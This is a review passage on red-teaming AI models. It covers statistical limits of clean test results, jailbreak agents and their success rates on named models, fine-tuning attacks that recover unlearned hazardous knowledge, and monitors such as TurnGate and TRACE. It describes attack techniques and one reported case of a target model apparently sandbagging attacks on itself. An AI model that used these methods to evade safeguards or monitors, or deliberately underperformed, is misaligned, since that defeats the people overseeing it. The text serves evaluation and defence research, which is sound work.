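For 300 tries, the bound is about 1%. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not establish that a treatment is harmless. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 tries without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995.

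A determined attacker can still break a target whose failure rate is bounded at 1%. A target that fails on average once in 200 tries has a 22% chance of getting through 300 tries without a failure, but an attacker with 1,000 tries has a 99.3% chance of breaking it.

A clean result on a test of ordinary size can still be strong evidence against common failures, but it is almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with a certain failure rate and one with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds almost 14-fold towards the safer hypothesis. If the higher rate is 0.01%, the same result shifts them by less than 3%.

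The bound applies only to the kinds of attempt in the sample. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate for one threat model, which specifies how likely each kind of attack is. If all 300 tries were role-play queries in English, the bound covers only the failure rate for such queries from that attacker. It would be the same even if the target failed on every request in some other language.

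Adaptive tries weaken the bound further because they aren't independent. Even among fixed prompts, variations on one idea tend to fail together. Kaur corrects for this approximately by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 tries count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to 1.9%. For an adaptive agent, Kaur counts the whole run as a single trial. If the agent sends 300 queries in ten separate runs of 30, there are ten trials, and the upper bound on the chance that a run succeeds is 26%.

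One failed run by a strong agent can be better evidence that a target is safe than thousands of failed fixed prompts. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs against unsafe targets and 10% against acceptably safe ones. A failed run is nine times as likely with a safe target as with an unsafe one. If fixed prompts succeed once in 1,000 tries on an unsafe target and once in 2,000 on a safe one, a tester would need about 4,400 failures in a row to get equally strong evidence. But if the agent also succeeds in 85% of its runs against safe targets, a failed run is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe target. These rates are Kaur's illustrations. To measure the real ones, a developer would have to run the agent on a model with a known weakness, and Kaur notes that almost no developers report doing this.

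The rates also depend on the weakness. If none of the agent's strategies could expose a particular weakness, the agent will fail equally often on targets with and without it, so failed runs are no evidence about that weakness, however many there are.

### Why some failures stay out of reach

**Refusals carry little information.** Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure the information that a reply gives about success in bits. If each reply gives *I* bits, the number of queries an attacker needs to bring its chance of failure down to ε is roughly:

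*N* ≈ log₂(1/ε) / *I*

With ε at 5%, an attacker needs about 43 queries if each reply gives 0.1 bits of information and about 430 if each gives 0.01 bits. A target that answers every query with the same refusal gives almost no information, so the attacker can only guess.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested this on seven models with three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning. The ratios matter more than the absolute counts, since PAIR averaged only a few dozen queries per success on 2023 models. Their proof doesn't fully justify the numerator for a yes-or-no outcome, which contains at most one bit. In the experiments, however, the query counts of adaptive attacks fell in inverse proportion to the information in each reply.

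**The agent can't tell what stopped it.** A deployed system may have a filter that blocks queries before the model processes them, a model trained to refuse, and another filter that blocks finished answers. All three can produce the same standard refusal. If the output filter blocked the answer, an agent that switches strategies discards one that had already worked on the model. Casper and colleagues note that black-box access also prevents testers from studying filters separately from the model. If a filter stopped every attack, testers learn little about how the model would behave without it.

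Nasr and colleagues give some idea of how much this ignorance lowers an attacker's success rate. They attacked MELON, a defence against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads). Their search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when it knew the full design.

**Libraries start from tactics that people already know.** *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) notes that attacker models usually work from examples chosen by people. Some tactics that people discovered did not emerge naturally from automated search, yet worked on many models once they were known. In a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time. The comparison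 favours the people, because there were more than 500 of them and only one had to succeed. Still, the search missed a working attack in almost a third of the cases.

**The attacker model may not be good enough.** Panfilov and colleagues ran four attacks, including PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, across more than 600 attacker-target pairs. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A target's vulnerability fell gradually as its score approached the best attacker's, then rapidly once its score was higher. A failed search may therefore mean only that the attacker was weaker than the target. Capability may not be the whole cause, because newer models probably also have better safety training. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores predicted, which suggests that safety training has a separate effect.

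**The attacker model may also refuse to attack.** Safety-trained models usually decline this work, so Panfilov and colleagues first removed the safeguards from their 22 attacker models. A tester who leaves the safeguards in place may get weaker attacks without noticing. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, tested an extreme case in which the target writes the next attack on itself. Refusals rose to 47.8% of tasks, from 13.9% when a separate session of the same model wrote the attacks, and the attack success rate fell from 63.2% to 46.2%.

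Refusals don't explain the whole drop. In one set-up, the model refused only 3.6% of the time, but success on direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, though they don't claim to know the model's motives. Whatever the cause, this is a problem for testers, because refusals are easy to count, but an attacker model that keeps writing weak attacks will make the target look robust.

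**Strategies written in ordinary language produce queries in ordinary language.** Some strings that look like gibberish to a person also work as jailbreaks, but Casper and colleagues judge that black-box searches and human intuition would be very unlikely to find them. The space is too large to search exhaustively, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. This limit comes from searching over strategies rather than from black-box access. Best-of-N and some genetic attacks alter the raw text using only the target's replies, though they have no gradient to guide them.

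### What fuller access finds

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had mostly relied on black-box access, as far as the public knew. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough. White-box access lets an auditor compute gradients, study the model's internal states and fine-tune it. They also described "outside-the-box" access, which adds documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

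Casper and colleagues argue that internal access can provide evidence that a failure is absent. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. Querying the model can only produce examples where it does or doesn't. But if no classifier can recover the user's politics from the model's internal states, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect, and their paper is a review rather than an experiment.

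Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured part of the gap. They used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that eight different methods had trained to forget hazardous biology knowledge. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change the input and six "tampering" attacks that change the model's weights or internal states. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, where guessing gives about 25%. These are the scores for the best version from four of the methods:

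| Forgetting method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who only sent queries to the Representation Rerouting model would probably conclude that the knowledge was gone, but a short fine-tuning run recovered most of it. TAR resisted fine-tuning better, but it damaged the model so badly that the model had trouble producing fluent text.

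Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private input attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. The fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps.

Two of the five input attacks used gradients, so the comparison isn't strictly between black-box and white-box tests. An attacker with only text access would probably have found even less with these methods. But the input attacks were all single-turn and the models all came from one small base model, so a good multi-turn agent might have recovered more. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern with jailbreaks, but on only nine models.

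The meaning of these results depends on who can tamper with the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its tampering score measures a real risk. According to *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for such tests, the best open-weight models are only several months behind closed ones. A closed model's score is harder to interpret, because a model can retain knowledge that no query would bring out. Che and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what future input attacks might achieve. Adding tampering results modestly improved their predictions of the worst input attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

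White-box tests can miss failures too. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new gradient-based attack algorithms by repeatedly modifying and testing more than 30 published ones. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best published algorithm succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the best algorithms from two separate runs of the agents reached 75% and 80%. A white-box test limited to the published algorithms would have underestimated the attack success rate by about 30 percentage points.

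The agents also developed algorithms on three small models and then applied them to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The best algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned version of an earlier algorithm. These results do not measure the advantage of white-box over black-box access, because *Claudini* includes no black-box agent for comparison. Nasr and colleagues had already reached 96% against the same defence, on a different test, with a search that needed no gradients. They consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend working directly with text.

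The *Claudini* agents also depended on existing ideas, even with access to gradients. Most of their progress came from recombining published algorithms and tuning the settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one published algorithm, its best training loss (a measure of how far the attack is from forcing the desired output) was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it started with the full collection.

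### Ways to narrow the gap

A growing strategy library makes an agent less reliant on tactics that people already know. However, the library grows mainly from successful attacks, and a target that refuses everything provides none. The agent can collect new strategies on weaker targets instead, but may then miss those that work only on more capable models. If the *Claudini* results are typical, most new entries will also be combinations of old ones.

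Richer feedback from the judge helps when replies differ in ways a yes-or-no verdict would hide, such as when some are partial answers. It can't help when the replies are identical refusals because, as Kaur notes, rescoring a result can't add information the result didn't contain. If a judge scores two identical refusals differently, the difference is noise. Panfilov and colleagues found that the choice of in-loop judge made no difference to success when the attacker had many tries. Better feedback may therefore mainly save queries rather than help the attacker find new failures.

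An attacker can also practise on an open model and send the finished attacks to a closed one. The open model gives more detailed feedback than a flat refusal, and its gradients can lead to strings that natural-language strategies miss. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way. But an attack transfers only if both models share the weakness. Feng and colleagues found that attackers trained only on Llama 3.1 8B did poorly against the best-protected models of 2026. The *Claudini* algorithms worked on a new model, but they needed that model's gradients, so an attacker who sees only text cannot use them.

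The newest idea is to have the target explain why an attack failed, because different failures can look the same from outside. Kang and colleagues tested it in October 2026 on AI agents that use tools in simulated workplaces. An agent that takes no harmful action may have rejected the attack, run into a tool error or never found the file it needed, and each failure calls for a different response. Either the target, in the same session, or a separate critic explained the failure, and a separate attacker wrote the next attempt. Attacks succeeded 63.2% of the time when the target explained the failure and 57.3% when the critic did. The target's explanations beat the critic's by 7.4 points for prompt injection and 2.9 for direct requests.

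The target's advantage seems to come partly from information the critic lacks. When Kang and colleagues removed the target's reasoning from its session before asking for an explanation, success fell by 6 to 17 points. The overall gain is modest, though, and they report no margins of error. Their detailed tables list identical results for direct attacks in two of the four workplaces, so the finer breakdowns may contain mistakes. The method may not carry over to chat jailbreaks, which they didn't test. It also can't identify an external filter unless the filter's decision appears in the target's session.

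None of these methods removes the limit on the attacker model's ability. That takes a stronger attacker model, or people.

### The case for black-box tests

Most outside attackers have only text access, so a black-box test matches what they can do. It also covers the whole system, including the filters and the system prompt, so its results reflect how the system behaves in practice. A white-box test of the model alone may find a weakness that the filters would have blocked. A black-box test also works on a model of any design. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit.

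These advantages matter most for a closed model. If its developer wants to know whether a customer could jailbreak it within 100 queries, a good black-box agent can test that directly with the same number of queries. A fine-tuning test might find dangerous knowledge that no customer could reach. For an open-weight model, however, a black-box test leaves out fine-tuning, an attack that anyone with the weights can carry out.

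Even for a closed model, the test has to give its agent everything an outside attacker could have. That includes an attacker model without safeguards, attacks prepared on open models, and enough separate runs to represent many people trying at once.

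## How current models and monitors hold up

In tests published in 2026, adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against some models and more than 90% of the time against others. Each rate was measured with one attack, one budget and one judge, and a better attacker could exceed it. A provider can also run monitors alongside its model. Some monitors stop most of the attacks that get past the model's training, though they often make the service worse for ordinary users.

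### Success rates on recent models

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson ran *X-Teaming* and ActorBreaker against six models, with Qwen2.5 32B as the attacker model. They used 159 HarmBench requests and gave each attack five turns. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. They then gave failed attacks up to five more turns, starting from a history cut down to its effective horizon. These are the success rates, in percent:

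| Target | ActorBreaker, five turns | X-Teaming, five turns | X-Teaming, with five more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.7 | 80.5 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 37.1 | 67.9 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.4 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11.3 | 23.9 | 42.8 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 13.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2 | 13.8 | 33.9 |

Even within this one study, the models' ranking depends on the attack and the budget. Llama 3.3 is more vulnerable than Qwen3 to *X-Teaming* but less vulnerable to ActorBreaker. GPT-5.6 Luna has the lowest rate after five turns of *X-Teaming*, two requests below Muse-Glimmer, but after the extra turns it is 13 requests above Muse-Glimmer. The gap between GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash is more reliable because it is large in all three columns.

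Tan and colleagues tested lighter commercial models with their agent JSB, which sends fresh queries instead of holding a conversation. With ten queries for each of 100 AdvBench requests, JSB succeeded on 19% of them against Claude Haiku 5.5, 66% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% against GPT-4.1 mini, a model from 2025. The attacker model was Mixtral 8x7B, and the final judge was HarmBench's classifier.

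These results don't establish that GPT-5.6 Luna, at 13.8%, is safer than Claude Haiku 5.5, at 19%, because the two studies tested no model in common and used different requests, attacks, attacker models, budgets and judges. Any of these differences could account for the five-point gap. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the budget and the judge, one attack's success rate on GPT-5 fell from 81% to 11%. The attacker's training also matters, as SEMA-Auto's results on GPT-6 Astra showed.

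### Cisco's test of 15 commercial models

The largest of these comparisons is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 27, 2026), a report from the networking company Cisco. Cisco tested 15 closed models with 2,006 single prompts each and a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks from five strategy families, including role-play and Crescendo. The models ran without the system prompts and content filters of finished products. Cisco's own pipeline produced the success labels, and the report does not cover the mix of automated and human review.

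Multi-turn success ranged from 7.89% on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning switched off. Switching reasoning on lowered Grok's rate to 43.47%. These are some of the other results, in percent:

| Target | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |

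A low rate on single prompts therefore predicted the multi-turn rate poorly, and the three Nova models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts.

The attack strategy made less difference on average than the choice of model. Across all 15 models, the average success rate ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo to 29.89% for role-play, while the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart within each attack family. A single model can still be much weaker against one attack family than another, so Conley and Chang recommend publishing a separate success rate for each family.

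Cisco's rate is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, with an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation, so it differs from the share of harmful requests that succeeded, which is the rate used elsewhere in the literature. Attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the results less certain than if the attacks were independent. With about 466 attacks per model, the margin of error for GPT-5.4 would be about 4 percentage points if all the attacks were independent and almost 9 if every attack in a conversation had the same outcome. Claude Opus 4.5 at 11% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 16% are too close to rank with confidence.

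In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also gives a success rate of 88%. That matches the May figure for Grok, which covers many kinds of request, so it can't be taken as the success rate of a five-turn attack on the other three chatbots.

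### What a monitor can see

Li and colleagues distinguish three scopes for a monitor, according to how much of an attack it reads:

| Scope | What the monitor reads | Attacks it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | The current query and reply | Queries that contain the whole harmful request | Escalation in small steps |
| One session | A full conversation | Escalation, and changes of approach within the conversation | Tasks split between conversations |
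| Linked sessions | Several conversations together | Split tasks, parallel branches and repeated fresh attempts | Conversations the provider cannot link |

Widening a monitor's scope helps more against some agents than others. Crescendo and *X-Teaming* work within a conversation, so a session monitor can examine the sequence of turns. PAIR and JSB use only one turn per session, so a session monitor gets no more text than a turn monitor unless the provider links the queries, for example by account.

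Some agents also delete refused exchanges from the conversation, so a monitor that reads only the history sent with the latest query won't see those refusals. They remain in the provider's log of every call, where a monitor can detect repeated attempts.

Li and colleagues tested escalation and strategy changes experimentally, but they only analyzed how branching and split-session attacks work, without testing them. Their analysis shows what a monitor would need to read, but not how accurately it could link sessions in practice.

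### New wording, same goal

A check for known phrasings compares each message with recorded jailbreaks. When an agent switches from role-play to an appeal to authority, its queries no longer resemble the stored role-play prompts. An escalating attack may open with questions that contain no jailbreak phrasing. Checks for strange text do no better. Tan and colleagues tried a filter that blocks prompts to which a small language model assigns unusually low probability, and it left the success rates of all four attacks unchanged. Attacker models write fluent prose, so the small model probably assigned their queries normal probabilities.

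The agent's goal changes much less than its wording. In tests by Song and colleagues, changing the strategy altered a query's embedding far less than changing the request did. A monitor that reads the whole session can therefore detect when a user keeps returning to the same forbidden goal, moves closer to it with each turn, or tries a new justification after each refusal. But a chemistry student may also keep returning to one topic, so persistence alone is weak evidence of an attack.

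A monitor that averages risk over turns can miss one dangerous turn among several mild ones, a flaw it shares with HarmNet's pruning rule. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that found averaging insufficient for this kind of detection. *THRD* (2026) describes a monitor that combines the current turn's risk with signals from the history and the target's reply. After its first refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation. This stops an agent from rewording its way past a refusal in the same conversation, but the agent can start a new one. A user who triggers a false alarm also has to start again.

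### Pass or block

TurnGate, which Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, introduced in May, is a session monitor that reads each reply before the user does. At every turn it receives the conversation so far, the new query and the target's candidate reply, and it either passes the reply or blocks it. Shen and colleagues define the right moment to block as:

*t*\* = the first turn at which the conversation, including the candidate reply, contains enough information to carry out the harmful goal

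The definition depends on the replies as well as the queries. If the target answers a suspicious question with only general information, the conversation may never reach *t*\*, and there is nothing to block. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't distinguish this conversation from one that does reach *t*\*.

To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues ran a tree-search attacker against commercial models and had an evaluator mark *t*\* in each successful attack. The training and test data contain 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless dialogues on chemistry and cybersecurity, with similar technical vocabulary in both. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model first on the labels and then with rewards. They rewarded it for passing replies before *t*\* and blocking at *t*\*, and penalized it for blocking too early, missing *t*\* or blocking a harmless dialogue.

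These are the results on held-out dialogues, in percent:

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Attacks blocked at *t*\* | Attacks blocked earlier | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, a general safety filter | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the queries | 64.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Same base as TurnGate, trained on whole-dialogue labels | 60.9 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
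| TurnGate | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

TurnGate stops 82% of the attacks in time. Half of those blocks come too early by its own definition, but blocking an actual attacker early doesn't harm ordinary users. A better measure of the harm to them is the share of harmless dialogues that TurnGate interrupts, which is 16.6%. The comparison with Llama Guard and GPT-5.2 favours TurnGate because neither had trained on these attacks. The model trained on whole-dialogue labels had trained on them, and it missed fewer attacks than TurnGate but interrupted 39% of harmless dialogues.

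False alarms can still outnumber real detections. If 10 of 1,000 technical conversations were attacks, TurnGate would stop about 8 of them and interrupt about 164 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms, because Shen and colleagues chose harmless dialogues that resemble attacks.

A provider can trade missed attacks against false alarms by moving the threshold at which TurnGate blocks. The threshold matters more than how many later turns are used to train each decision. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson retrained TurnGate using fewer of those turns. The versions performed differently at the original threshold, but almost the same once each had a suitable threshold.

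TurnGate is less effective against an attacker that can respond to it. When the tree-search attacker adapted to what TurnGate let through, it succeeded on 26% of requests in one round of five attempts and on almost 68% in five rounds. Five independent rounds at 26% would give 78%, so much of the increase may come from repetition. TurnGate still did better than the alternatives at every budget, and Shen and colleagues call the delay it adds negligible. TurnGate missed more attacks on subjects outside its training data.

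### Training the model on attack conversations

A developer can also train the target itself to recognise multi-turn attacks. *X-Teaming* turns its attacks into a training set, XGuard-Train, which pairs adversarial conversations with safe replies. He et al. point out that the labels in such data usually apply to whole conversations or examples, so the model may learn to refuse too broadly unless developers carefully mix in helpful conversations.

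Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared a model trained this way with several other defences and their own. (Their TRACE is unrelated to He and colleagues' method for training attackers.) Before each reply, their version of Llama 3.1 8B writes out four things:

1. Any signs of manipulation in the conversation, from a list of 11 such as appeals to authority and gradual escalation.
2. The best harmless and the best malicious explanation of what the user wants, each with a plausibility score from 1 to 10.
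3. An overall risk score from 1 to 5.
4. A decision, which follows from the risk score: answer at 1 or 2, answer cautiously at 3, and decline at 4 or 5.

The second step is meant to keep the model from refusing just because the topic is sensitive, or answering just because the last question looks innocent. *ShallowDefend* (2026) similarly has the model assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before it responds.

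Miah and colleagues tested the defences with seven multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful requests, using GPT-5.2 with each attack's own judging method. They measured the cost to ordinary users with harmless prompts that look sensitive:

| Defence | Average attack success | Sensitive but harmless prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard, adapted to conversations | 55.1% | 90.3% |
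| X-Guard, trained on *X-Teaming*'s data | 44.4% | 87.5% |
| STAIR, which reasons about safety before answering | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 93.3% |

Training on attack conversations helped, but *X-Teaming*, the kind of attack that supplied X-Guard's training data, still succeeded against X-Guard on 58.3% of requests. TRACE reduced that to 20.8%. TRACE was trained on five of the seven attacks, but the other two succeeded on 20.0% and 19.2% of requests, only slightly above its average. The same training also worked on a second model, Qwen3 8B, reducing average attack success from 77.0% to 13.8%.

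TRACE's reasoning supports the idea that evidence accumulates over a session. In its reasoning, TRACE identified at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of attack conversations at the first turn and 85% at the seventh, compared with almost none in harmless conversations. Some of that increase may be a selection effect, because attacks that succeed early never reach the seventh turn.

The harmless prompts in the table were single messages, so the 93.3% doesn't measure how often TRACE wrongly refuses in a long conversation about a sensitive subject. TRACE also adds an average of 251 reasoning tokens per turn in ordinary conversations, which a user would notice mainly as delay. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the design might find ways around it.

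### Checking the reply instead of the query

A harmful answer usually contains the harmful content whatever strategy produced it, so an output check can look for that content without recognising the strategy. Output checks are weakest when each reply contains only a harmless-looking part of the answer, which is why TurnGate reads the candidate reply together with the conversation.

Tan and colleagues compared filters on prompts and replies, using Qwen2.5 7B as the target and ten queries per request. Without a filter, JSB succeeded on 86% of requests. Llama Guard lowered this to 47% when applied to the prompts and to 28% when applied to the replies. A filter based on Jev, the model that steers JSB, lowered it to 1%.

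The Jev filter's result against JSB is weak evidence, because JSB stops when Jev's score reaches 0.7 and the filter blocks anything that scores at least 0.5. The filter was therefore certain to block every reply that JSB accepted as a success. The results for PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo are better evidence, because these attacks use other judges and their success rates still fell to between 1% and 4%. But Tan and colleagues applied all the filters after the attacks had finished, to the prompt or reply each attack had selected, so none of the agents could adapt to them. The test also contained only harmful requests, so it can't measure how often the filters block harmless ones.

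*D-Judge* describes a defence that rewrites the target model's replies, without changing their meaning, so that the attacker's in-loop judge gives misleading scores. This could disrupt an agent that uses those scores to choose strategies, but it would not affect SEMA, which writes all its messages in advance.

### What account limits add

Rate limits and suspensions make it harder to send many queries, but they don't make any single query less likely to succeed. If a provider suspends an account after five suspicious queries, an attacker who needs 40 has to obtain eight accounts. On Claude Haiku 5.5, JSB succeeded on 14% of requests within five queries and 31% within 40, so the attacker would need seven more accounts to raise the success rate by 17 percentage points.

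A limit is worth more when the model is already hard to attack. Miah and colleagues ran AutoDAN-Turbo against Llama 3.1 8B with and without TRACE:

| | Success within 3 attempts | Success within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without TRACE | 67.5% | 90.8% |
| With TRACE | 11.7% | 38.3% |

Limiting the attacker to three attempts instead of ten would lower success by about a quarter without TRACE and by more than two thirds with it. The limit has less effect on an undefended model because successful attacks usually take only a few attempts.

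Suspensions also make false alarms more harmful. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 16.6% of harmless technical conversations, as TurnGate did, and the provider suspends any account with three blocks. A researcher with 20 such conversations would have about a 67% chance of losing the account, if the errors were independent. A provider could reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence to suspend an account than to block a reply, or by having a person review the account before suspending it.

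### GPT-Red

Developers can use an adaptive attacker to train a model as well as to test it. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to harden GPT-5.6. GPT-Red trained against a group of defender models. It earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting them, so each side had to keep improving as the other did. A fixed dataset such as XGuard-Train doesn't change as the defender improves.

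GPT-Red's results concern prompt injection, so they are not direct evidence about users who try to jailbreak a model in conversation. But OpenAI's team reported that GPT-Red found a class of attack they had never seen before, which suggests that an attacker trained against improving defenders can find tactics people don't already know. OpenAI has decided not to release GPT-Red.
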